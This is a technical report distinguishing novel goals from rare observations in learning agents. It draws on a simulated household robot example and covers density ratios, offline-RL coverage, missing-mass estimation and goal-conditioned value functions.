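# Novel goals and rare observations: two different difficulties for learning agents

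## What makes a situation new, and what makes it rare

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and improves its choices through experience. That experience can fall short in two ways. The agent may meet something new, such as a goal it was never given in training, and have to rely on what it knows about other goals. It may also meet something rare, such as an object that appeared only twice in training, and have to learn enough from those two examples.

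Ordinary speech and much of the technical literature don't clearly distinguish these two difficulties. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) found that decades of work and thousands of papers had produced no consistent definition of novelty. It therefore helps to define the terms first, using a small example.

### A household agent and its fifty objects

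A simulated robot is learning to lift objects in a simulated room. Each episode, meaning one complete attempt, opens with an instruction such as "lift the cup". The agent's *observation* is a camera image and the text of the instruction. The *goal* is the outcome that the instruction describes. Lifting the right object earns a *reward* of 1, and lifting a wrong one earns 0. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Because this policy takes a description of the goal as one of its inputs, it is usually called a goal-conditioned policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes so that it collects more reward. In supervised learning, the program learns from inputs with the right answers attached, such as photographs of the objects with their names, and does not act.

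The example simplifies Zipf's Playroom, a test environment from Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*. There are fifty objects, and they do not turn up equally often. Their frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank:

$$p(k) = \frac{1}{Z}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $k$ is the object's rank, $\alpha$ sets how steeply probability falls with rank, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In an example where $\alpha$ is 2 and each episode concerns one object, the cup ranks first and a candle snuffer ranks fiftieth. The cup then appears in about 62 percent of episodes and the snuffer in about one in 4,000. The ten rarest objects together appear in about three episodes in a thousand. An agent that failed on all ten and succeeded on everything else would still earn its reward 99.7 percent of the time.

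The probabilities with which situations, goals and labels come up while a system learns form its *training distribution*. Everything with a probability above zero belongs to the *support* of that distribution. The few frequent items are its head, and the many infrequent ones are its tail. In this report, "rare" means in the tail but still inside the support, like the snuffer. If the simulator contains no jukeboxes, a jukebox lies outside the support and is "novel". "Unseen" means absent from the actual training run. The snuffer has a better than one in three chance of never appearing in a run of 4,000 episodes, in which case it would be unseen but not novel. Many papers also use "out-of-distribution", a looser term for inputs from a distribution other than the training one.

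### Two kinds of goal, two kinds of object

Now suppose training includes instructions to lift any of the fifty objects, but instructions to move an object onto the tray for only nine of the ten most common, leaving out the cup. The agent has lifted the cup thousands of times and has moved spoons, bowls and books, but nobody has told it to move the cup.

| | Common object | Rare object |
|---|---|---|
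| **Familiar goal** | "Lift the cup." Recall, from thousands of episodes. | "Lift the candle snuffer." Recall, from a few episodes. |
| **New goal** | "Move the cup to the tray." Recombination of two things the agent knows well. | "Move the candle snuffer to the tray." Recombination, with one of the parts barely learned. |

The agent can lift the cup by repeating what worked before. Lifting the snuffer isn't a new task either, but the agent has to recall it from perhaps 25 episodes in a run of 100,000, and between those episodes thousands of updates about cups and spoons change the same network. If the agent picks up a candlestick instead, it probably never properly learned which object the word "snuffer" names.

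Moving the cup is a different problem. The agent can recognise a cup from any angle and can carry things to the tray, but it has never done the two together. A policy that had learned "move" only as a habit attached to particular objects would fail here, however many cups it had lifted. Moving the snuffer also requires the agent to combine parts in a new way, but it has not learned one of those parts reliably. The Playroom includes a test of this kind. Its agents practise putting objects somewhere with only the ten most common of the fifty objects, and Chan and colleagues describe the test as especially difficult for that reason.

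This agent cannot work out what "polish the cup" means by recombining what it knows about lifting and moving, because it has never met the verb "polish". *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a similar distinction drawn by the psychologist D. E. Berlyne. A stimulus is relatively novel when it combines familiar features in a new way, and absolutely novel when some of its features have never occurred before. Moving the cup is therefore only relatively novel, while polishing it is absolutely novel, at least for an agent that knows instructions only as words paired with rewards.

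### Where research has looked for each

Research on acting has mostly approached novelty through goals and tasks. In the standard formulation, each problem has a *context*, which *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes as the task, goal or environment that the agent has to solve. The experimenter picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the agent must handle the test set without further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this split to define the field's central problem, and recent work still follows it. For example, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) seeks policies that carry over from a few training contexts to nearby unseen ones.

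It is less clear than it looks whether the test contexts are strictly novel. In the 2024 paper's version, the training and test sets share no contexts, but both come from the same distribution. A test context therefore has probability zero in the episodes the agent trains on, but it is merely unseen relative to the original draw, which could have picked it for training.

Research on improbability has mostly dealt with improbable inputs. In supervised learning, the typical problem is a collection of photographs in which a few classes have many pictures and most have only a few. In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers often study three related problems separately: learning from unbalanced classes, learning a class from a few examples, and noticing that an input belongs to no known class. They proposed treating all three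 as one spectrum, along which the number of training pictures per class drops from thousands to a few to none.

Researchers usually associate novelty with goals and rarity with observations, but goals can also be rare and observations can also be novel. "Lift the candle snuffer" is a rare goal, and in Zipf's Labyrinth, a companion to the Playroom, whole tasks follow a Zipfian distribution, so the last of thirty comes up a thirtieth as often as the first. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) uses the same set of tasks. In *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for testing how agents respond to change, the agent's mission and rewards stay the same, but a door that used to open with one key may suddenly require two, which leads to observations that never occurred before.

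### Outliers and novelties

When counting examples, such as photographs, it is reasonable to treat novelty as the extreme of rarity, where the count reaches zero. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that hides unfamiliar objects in a Minecraft-like world, instead distinguishes the two by how an event relates to the agent's existing model. An *outlier* is a rare event that the model expects, even if only seldom. A *novelty* differs so much from the model that detecting it suggests the model needs revising.

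For the household agent, a snuffer on the table is an outlier. The agent's model of the world includes snuffers and assigns them a low probability, and one more sighting confirms that model. A jukebox on the table, however, fits none of the model's categories. If the agent classifies it as the nearest thing it knows, perhaps a large radio, it needs a fifty-first category to correct the mistake, because better estimates of how often each of the fifty known objects occurs cannot do so.

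Others distinguish new situations from rare ones in much the same way. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on open-world novelty called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the programme defined novelties as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives an example with cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, would be an outlier among cats; a newly bred kind of cat would be a novelty, because the distribution of cats has changed; and a dog would be an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution.

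The review then drops these distinctions because it considers the methods for detecting all three essentially the same, since each looks for points in regions of low probability. This is right about detectors, and it is a real difficulty, because a low score alone does not show which of the three caused it. But the distinction matters for what should happen after detection. The review itself notes that practitioners often discard outliers as noise, whereas novelties require them to update the model.

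Barto and colleagues object more directly to treating low probability as novelty. An event that happened once, years ago, and resembled nothing else may get a very low estimated probability, yet a person would recognise it immediately if it happened again. They associate low probability with *surprise*, a mismatch between what the agent expected and what it got. One common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the event's probability. Finding the car locked just after pressing "unlock" is surprising, even though a locked car is not novel. They add that the low-probability view assumes the system can represent every possible input in advance. A classifier with fifty outputs cannot give the jukebox a low probability if it has no output for jukeboxes.

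Some sources use these words differently. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, uses "novelty" for a measure of how infrequently a state has occurred, which is rarity in this report's terms.

### New to whom, and under what description

Whether an object is new or rare depends on the agent's experience. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, call novelty "an agent-specific concept" and illustrate it with a robot that greets hotel guests. A guest named David is novel when he first arrives. The robot asks his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him, so he is no longer novel on his next visit. He would still be novel to a robot at another hotel. Likewise, candle snuffers would not be rare to an agent that was raised in a house lit by candles and saw them every day.

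It is less obvious what should count as the agent's experience. Boult and colleagues write the condition for a new state of the world $w'$ as

$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta$$

In words, even the most similar state in the agent's past, $E$, differs from $w'$ by more than a threshold $\delta$. They state explicitly that $E$ holds what the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. Barto and colleagues instead call an observation novel when memory holds nothing close enough to it. If the network retained nothing from its 25 episodes, the snuffer is novel by this second definition but not by the first. It is still rare in the training distribution, but the agent that has to lift it may be no better off than if it had never encountered it.

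Whether a situation is new also depends on how it is described, which enters through the function $D$. The simulator scatters the objects afresh in every episode, so nearly every image is new to the agent at the pixel level, even though most are routine when described as "a cup on a table". The anomaly-detection review gives the example of a dog whose fur matches some cat's. In raw pixels, that dog can be closer to the cat than various breeds of cat are to one another, and only a description in terms of whiskers and pupils separates it from the cats. Similarly, the instruction "move the cup" is outside the support of the training distribution when treated as a whole sentence, even though each of its words appeared in training.

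Rarity also depends on the description. Barto and colleagues repeat an example from the theorist G. Palm, in which a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 astonishes people and a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 does not, although the two are equally probable. According to Palm, people respond to the probability that a draw fits the description. Hardly any draws fit a description as simple as "the first six numbers", while a vast number fit "six numbers in no particular order".

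Whether a situation is new also depends on what the agent can perceive. If someone fills the familiar cup with lead, the world contains something new, but the camera image looks the same, and the agent will find out only when it tries to lift the cup. A transmission glitch can produce an image unlike any before, even though nothing in the room has changed. Boult and colleagues therefore define novelty separately for the world, for the observation and for the agent's own judgment, and the three can differ. They also allow that a change in frequencies alone may count as novelty in the world. On that reading, a household that suddenly acquires twenty candle snuffers is novel. This report would not call it new, because candle snuffers were already inside the support and only their probability has changed.

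## Zero probability and small probability: the formal difference

The twenty extra candle snuffers and the jukebox both change the probabilities of what the robot encounters. The density ratio measures both changes, and it is finite for the snuffers but infinite for the jukebox.

### The density ratio

The density ratio divides the probability of an input $x$ at test time by its probability in training:

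$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Suppose the robot trains in the room where cups account for 62 percent of episodes, then moves to a house where each of the fifty objects accounts for 2 percent. The ratio of an object's frequency in the house to its frequency in training is about 0.03 for the cup and about 81 for the snuffer.

These ratios let an engineer estimate the robot's failure rate in the new house without going there. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the robot fails on input $x$ and 0 if it succeeds. Then

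$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The left side is the failure rate in the new house. The right side is an average over episodes from the old room. The engineer takes 100,000 old episodes that the robot did not learn from, counts each snuffer episode 81 times and each cup episode 0.03 times, and calculates the weighted share of failures. About 25 of those episodes involve the snuffer, and after weighting they make up 2 percent of the total, matching their share in the new house. This method, called importance weighting, works only if nothing but the frequencies has changed, so that lifting a snuffer still takes the same movement.

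For a jukebox, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and there are no old episodes with a jukebox to reweight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training error equals the test error for every classifier if the training support covers the test support. Otherwise, the weighted error always falls short by the loss on the part that training missed. So if jukeboxes appear in 5 percent of episodes in the new house, the true failure rate lies between the weighted estimate and that estimate plus five percentage points, and more episodes from the old room cannot narrow this range.

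Fang and colleagues also show that weighting can still work when the training data miss part of the test region. They set up a classification task on a two-by-two grid of squares and trained only on the left two. Weighting worked well in one version of the task and failed completely in another. Their own method worked in both, but it also used four labelled points, one from each square, so it had data from the two squares left out of training.

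A finite ratio can also cause problems. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), a few examples with very large weights can dominate the result, and the usual error bounds require the average squared ratio to be finite. In the household example that average is about 28, so by a common rule of thumb the 100,000 old episodes are only as informative as about 3,600 from the new house.

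The problem can get much worse even when all test observations stay within the training support. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 2 at test time. The ratio is finite at every point, but it grows without limit and its average square is infinite. The weighting formula still holds on average, but an estimate from any one sample may be far off. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work avoids this case by assuming that the ratio is bounded or already known. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. A power of one half would reduce the snuffer's weight from 81 to 9.

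*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) inverts the ratio to get a worst-case measure. The measure is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events that are reasonably common at test time. In the house with equal frequencies, the snuffer has the smallest ratio, 1/81. The paper proves a learning guarantee for any case where the measure is above zero, but adds that most cases of practical interest may fall outside the guarantee, because the test distribution can include points that never occur in training.

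### Coverage in reinforcement learning

An agent's actions influence which situations it meets. This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. The log may come from a poor policy that rarely reached the situations a good policy would reach.

The *concentrability coefficient* measures this mismatch. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

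$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu_D(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. The coefficient is again a density ratio, taken where it is largest. If the best policy nudges a bowl aside in one step out of ten, and the logged policy did so in one step out of a thousand, the coefficient is at least 100.

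*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues from 2021 about $C^*$, the coefficient of the best policy. If $C^*$ is finite, a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H^2\,C^*}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The bound is proportional to $C^*$, so a log that covers the right moves a hundred times more thinly needs a hundred times more data. If $C^*$ is infinite, the survey states, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the log. This has to be read as a worst case. If the log contains two ways of grasping a cup and one plainly works better, an agent can choose that one even though a third, unlogged way is better still.

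The coefficient also lets us describe a new goal more exactly, because each goal has its own best policy and therefore its own coefficient. A log of the robot lifting things may cover "lift the cup" thoroughly but contain no example of a cup moving to the tray, which makes the coefficient for "move the cup to the tray" infinite. If the robot had instead carried objects around at random, the log might cover that goal well, even though nobody had ever given the instruction. An agent that knows what earns the reward would then have a new goal but no missing data.

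An agent cannot determine $C^*$ from the log, because it depends on the best policy, which the agent is trying to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and suggests approximate checks instead. It also contrasts offline agents, whose coverage is fixed by the log, with agents that can create their own coverage by exploring. An agent that explores before it knows its goal needs more data, because its coverage must be good enough for every possible reward.

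*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an agent can explore efficiently if some data distribution covers all the relevant policies well, even if the agent does not know that distribution. Coverage of the best policy alone does not guarantee efficient exploration.

### What more data can do

An event with probability $p$ has an *expected count* of $np$ in $n$ independent samples. The chance that it never appears is

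$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

so the expected count alone nearly determines whether training will miss it.

| Probability of the event | Samples | Expected count | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 | any number | 0 | 100% |

More data therefore solves the problem of rarity, and the number of episodes needed is proportional to $1/p$. One appearance is seldom enough to learn from, so the robot usually needs more than $1/p$ episodes. If it needs 25 snuffer episodes, it needs about 100,000 episodes in all.

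*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this a general form. Suppose one of a finite number of candidate rules gives every possible input its yes-or-no label, and any two of the rules disagree on at least one input. If every input has a positive probability of appearing in training, some finite sample size, possibly enormous, makes it very likely that the data will include a disagreement between every pair of rules. Only the true rule will then fit all the data.

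### What only an assumption can decide

Yang and colleagues also prove that this argument fails without full support. One way to see this is to consider any three rules. Because there are only two labels, at least two of the rules agree on each input. With infinitely many inputs, some pair must therefore agree on infinitely many of them. If all the training inputs come from those where that pair agrees, the learner receives the same data whichever of the two rules is true. It must then give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong for one of them wherever the two rules differ. Longer training doesn't help, even though the learner may see an endless variety of inputs.

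Yang and colleagues mention addition as a practical case. A model can fit five-digit sums perfectly and fail on six-digit ones, because rules other than true addition also fit five-digit sums.

Choosing between two such rules requires an assumption from outside the data, such as smoothness. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds that hold even when the test distribution lies entirely outside the training support, where the density ratio is infinite, provided that the function is smooth enough and the test points stay within a prescribed region. In low dimensions, however, keeping the fastest rates of learning while extrapolating makes the method exponentially unstable.

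A robot can also use symmetry to act where it has never practised. If it has practised only on the left half of a table, and the right half is its mirror image, it can reflect both the picture and the movement. If the right half turns out to be slippery, the assumption of symmetry was false, and practice on the left would never have revealed that.

A third candidate is composition, the assumption that a situation is made of parts whose effects add up. The robot has lifted the cup, lifted the spoon and moved the spoon. If the effects of verb and object simply add, then

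$$\text{move cup} = \text{move spoon} + \text{lift cup} - \text{lift spoon}$$

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) proves that some models with this additive form match every training combination exactly but still fail on combinations outside the "affine hull". The affine hull is the set of all weighted sums of training combinations whose weights add up to one. "Polish the cup" lies outside it because no weighted sum of lifting and moving contains polishing.

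A learner can also be right because of an assumption rather than its data. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true rule labels every number "no", and each rival rule makes one exception. A learner that prefers the rule without exceptions is correct from the start, but after any finite number of observations it still can't rule out an exception among the numbers it hasn't seen.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

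After 1,000 episodes, how likely is it that the next one will bring an object the robot has never met? The observed frequencies are no help, because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, they assign all the probability to things already seen. The probability that really belongs to unseen things is the *missing mass*. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is

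$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

where $\Phi_1$ is the number of items seen exactly once and $n$ is the sample size.

Items seen once can be used to estimate the total probability of items not seen at all, because the estimate and this missing mass have nearly the same expected value. An item of probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass, because it has to be absent from all $n$ samples, and $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected value of the estimate. These contributions differ only by a factor of $1-p$, which is close to one for rare items, and common items add almost nothing to either.

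In the household, about eleven objects should turn up exactly once in 1,000 episodes, which gives an estimate that 1.1 percent of future episodes will involve unseen objects. About eighteen of the fifty objects will not have turned up at all, and together they do account for roughly 1.1 percent of future episodes. A single run can differ from these averages. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case squared error between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$ for $n$ samples, so the typical error can be up to 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 0.8 with 10,000.

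The estimate needs no list of possible items and no assumption about how their probabilities decline, but it doesn't show which items are missing. The related Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will appear in further draws. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes both.

Neither estimator covers novel inputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines missing mass as a probability under the distribution that produced the sample, and a jukebox has probability zero under that distribution. The estimate measures how much of the known world the robot has yet to see, so it is a measure of rarity. After a million episodes in the old room it will be close to zero, and it will still be close to zero when the robot moves to a house with a jukebox in every room.

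### A difference of kind or of degree?

The distinction between zero and small probability is less useful if nothing has a probability of exactly zero. A bell curve gives some probability to every range of values, however extreme. A value more than six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion, so the expected number of such values in 10,000 samples is 0.00001. These values are inside the support, but an agent that trains on those samples has learned no more about them than about something outside it.

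*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) studies cases like this, where test points come from the same distribution as the training data but lie far beyond anything in the sample. Record-breaking weather is an example for a forecasting model. The paper says that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee needs further assumptions. The same problem arises with a novel input.

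Under weak conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes a standard shape, so a statistician can fit that shape to the moderately large observations and extend it to larger ones. The result depends heavily on $\gamma$, which describes how heavy the tail is. Measured in units of the tail's scale, the level that one in 10,000 observations exceeds lies 4.6 units beyond the level that 1 percent exceed if $\gamma = 0$, and 18 units beyond it if $\gamma = 0.5$. The sample provides evidence about $\gamma$, and more data will improve that evidence, but nothing comparable is available for the jukebox.

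So unlimited data could supply examples of an event with small probability, but not of one with zero probability. Within a particular sample, the two cases differ only in degree. An expected count far below one is nearly as bad as zero for an agent whose training is over, but the difference is decisive for someone deciding whether to collect more data.

It is also hard to tell from a sample whether an event has zero probability or only a small one. If an event has not occurred in 10,000 episodes, its probability could be zero or, at the usual 95 percent confidence, as high as 3 in 10,000. Fang and colleagues note that existing tests for a change of distribution can't show whether the support has changed as well. The way papers use these terms reflects the difficulty. *Mandoline* (2021) applies "support shift" to regions of low training density as well as to regions missing from the training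 data. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) starts from regions of zero training density but then treats the range that the sampled points cover as the support.

Identifying the support with the sample leads to a second, geometric objection. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point falls inside the hull of the training sample, and extrapolation otherwise. They cite a theorem that, when points are spread evenly through a ball in a high number of dimensions $d$, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the sample has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. For 100 dimensions, that is about eleven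 trillion. They also tested ImageNet photographs using features from a trained network. With 10 of its 512 features, 90 percent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features only 1 percent did. If being outside the hull makes an input new, then nearly every input is new, and the networks handle most of them well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether test images lie inside the hull depends on the choice of space. He compressed the 128 activities in a network's last hidden layer and found that eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy on two standard image collections. In that smaller space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. Closeness to training examples also predicted a correct answer better than being inside the hull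 did.

The objection does not apply to the definition of novelty as zero probability. In the theorem, the new point comes from the same ball as the training points, so its density ratio is exactly 1 and ordinary test error describes it well, although it lies outside the hull. The hull is determined by one sample, so a point can lie outside it and still be within the support of the distribution. The dispute does show how much both the hull and the support depend on the chosen description of the input.

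In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured how much each kind of shift reduces performance on a single task. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, received 1,000 input–output pairs and had to write the arithmetic program that produced them. The researchers listed about 7 million programs and mapped each one by the structure of its code and by the shape of the function it computes. None of the test programs appeared in the training sets.

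When only the proportions changed, models whose training favoured varied functions fell from solving 30.5 percent of test programs at the first attempt to about 10 percent. Models trained on a more diverse mixture solved about 19 percent of every test set, so the new sets were not simply harder. Success fell from 18.8 to 13.0 percent when the test programs had structures from outside the training region, but stayed at 13.1 percent when they computed functions from outside it.

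In this experiment, changing the frequencies reduced performance more than leaving the support did, and leaving the support reduced it under only one of the two descriptions. The models were small and wrote their programs without intermediate reasoning, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But losing a guarantee at the edge of the support evidently doesn't mean that performance collapses there. Under the changed proportions, the programs the models solved tended to be closer to training examples than the ones they failed on.

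### Novelty as dissimilarity and regret

Boult and colleagues also define novelty by distance from past experience. Novelty is then a matter of degree, and someone has to choose the cut-off, $\delta$. They add a second measure, *regret*, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. Regret separates the novelties that matter for a task from those that don't.

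Boult and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left or right. To compare two worlds, they start both from the same observed position, apply the action that would be best in the first, and measure how far apart the results are. They then tested agents that had the wrong physics built in and could not adapt. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length did not hurt performance, because the best push usually stayed the same. A constant sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, and stronger forces hurt it more.

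Combining regret with their three levels of novelty (world, observation and agent) yields several subtypes, shown here with household examples:

| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New in the world, in the observation and to the agent | A jukebox appears and the robot flags it as unknown |
| Imperceptible | New in the world, but not in the observation | Someone fills the cup with lead |
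| Faux | New only in the observation or to the agent | The camera glitches in an unchanged room |
| Ignored | New in the world or the observation, but not to the agent | The robot takes the jukebox for a radio |
| Managed | New in the world, with minimal regret | The tray has a new colour and the robot still finds it |
| Nuisance | Regret in the world and in the observation disagree | The usual grip fails on the leaden cup, though no camera could have suggested a better one |

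This classification suits a deployed agent because it requires no knowledge of the training distribution, but it handles rarity less well. A snuffer that never came up in training counts as novel, even though it was always in the support of the training distribution. If a snuffer came up even once in 100,000 episodes and the robot fails to lift the next one, Boult and colleagues would still class the case as "no novelty", despite the high regret.

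## Reaching goals that were never trained

A goal-conditioned policy produces an action for any goal it receives, even one it wasn't trained on. If someone asks the household robot to put the cup on a shelf it has never used, its network turns the request into numbers and then into a movement, just as it would for the tray. Whether the movement is right depends on how the network computes the action from the goal.

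### From goal to action

The network first encodes the goal, turning coordinates, a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers. A *value function* then estimates the agent's prospects. $V(s,g)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if its goal is $g$, and $Q(s,a,g)$ is the same estimate if it takes action $a$ first. In the definition that Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, use, reaching the goal pays 1, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In a world without chance, the best possible value is therefore

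$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{\,d(s,g)}$$

where $d(s,g)$ is the number of steps on the shortest route. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.90 and a goal a hundred steps away has a value of 0.37. The agent approaches its goal by choosing actions with a high $Q$. In practice, a separate policy network often learns to output such actions directly.

An ordinary value function covers only one goal. Leslie Kaelbling proposed learning values for many goals at once in 1993. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *universal value function approximators*, neural networks that take both the state and the goal as inputs. Such a network returns an estimate even for a goal it was never trained on.

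During training, the algorithm adjusts $Q(s,a,g)$ towards

$$r(s,g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, one step at a time. But a robot that almost never reaches its goal has no reward to spread.

*Hindsight experience replay*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves this by relabelling failed attempts. Suppose the robot has to put the cup on the tray but leaves it at the edge of the table, which earns no reward. The algorithm stores a second copy of the attempt with the goal changed to "cup at the edge of the table", so the final movement earns a reward. The relabelled copy is a valid example because the same movements did get the cup to the edge.

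Relabelling requires a way to check whether a state satisfies a goal. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a hindsight-replay agent with two such checks. The agent performed considerably worse when only exact matches counted than when it could use the task's true reward rule. With exact matching and camera images as input, it learned a simple reaching task but made no real progress on pushing an object or moving one between bins.

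Relabelling also changes which goals the agent has practised. Nobody told the robot to put the cup at the edge of the table, but it has now trained on that goal. A goal is completely unseen only if the agent has never been told to reach it and has never reached it by accident.

When a goal was never trained, the computation can go wrong at every stage. The encoder may output numbers unlike any it produced in training. Training never corrected the value function's estimates for this goal, and because the policy favours actions with high estimates, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. One bad movement can then put the robot in a state that it didn't encounter in training either.

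An unfamiliar goal can disrupt even the parts of a task that it should not affect, as Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) observed in *Bilinear Flow Policy*. Their robot arm learned to pick up a mug and put it on a plate from human demonstrations in which the plate was always in one part of the table. When they moved the plate elsewhere, an ordinary goal-conditioned policy often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug's position had not changed. The plate's new position should have changed only the second half of the task, but the policy takes the goal as an input for every movement, including the grasp.

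To reach a goal it was never trained on, a policy needs a correct assumption about how the right actions change with the goal. The available assumptions depend on whether the new goal lies between trained goals or beyond their range, or combines familiar parts in a new way.

### Between trained goals

If the robot has practised putting a cup 20 and 30 centimetres from the edge of the table, it can probably manage 25. This assumes smoothness, meaning that nearby goals require similar actions. It doesn't matter much here whether the new distance is novel or merely unseen.

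It does matter how the agent measures "nearby". Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be ten centimetres apart in a straight line but a hundred steps apart for a robot that has to go around. A policy that treats them as similar goals may drive into the wall. Park and colleagues therefore describe a goal by its distance in steps from every other state:

$$\varphi(g) = \big[\,d(s_1,g),\; d(s_2,g),\; \ldots,\; d(s_K,g)\,\big]$$

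The two points now have very different descriptions. The researchers call this kind of description a *dual goal representation* and prove that it keeps enough information for an optimal policy while discarding irrelevant detail. If each image can come from only one underlying situation, two images of the same situation get identical descriptions, even if the background differs.

The first test of the idea used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles that button and its neighbours. Instead of the board itself, the agent received the board's exact distances from 64 random positions. It learned faster and solved more puzzles. The distances contained no information that the board lacked, so the benefit came entirely from having the information in a more useful form.

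In larger tasks the true distances are unknown, so a network estimates them. It encodes the state and the goal separately and multiplies the two encodings to get a value. A separately trained policy then takes the goal's encoding as an input. Across 13 simulated tasks that gave positions directly, average success rose from 34 to 41 percent with one of the three learning algorithms. On a task with two cubes, success rose from 35 to 60 percent. But it fell from 47 to 31 percent for a four-legged robot dribbling a ball, and did not improve in two simple mazes. With camera images, success on two button puzzles fell from 22 and 65 percent to zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to encoding the goal image separately from the current one, and success with the original method also fell to zero when they made it encode the two images separately.

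One test of unfamiliar goals added random noise to the goals at evaluation time, and the dual representation was more robust to this noise than the original one. This supports the claim that the dual representation discards irrelevant detail, since the noisy coordinates are new values but describe almost the same place. The test is weaker evidence about places the agent has never reached, because the distances to those places come from a learned value function that has had no data about them.

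### Beyond the trained range

Smoothness helps less the further a goal lies from the trained ones. Symmetry can help at a distance. If someone rotates the whole table by 90 degrees, with the robot's gripper, the object and the goal all turning together, the correct movement rotates too. Tangri and colleagues write this as

$$\pi^*(Rs, Rg) = R\,\pi^*(s,g)$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. They build the property into the network for eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. The encoders output groups of eight numbers, one for each direction, and rotating the scene shifts the numbers around within each group. The value function multiplies matching numbers from the state–action encoding and the goal encoding, then adds up the products. Because a rotation shifts both encodings in the same way, the total stays the same, and whatever the network learns about one direction applies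 to the other seven.

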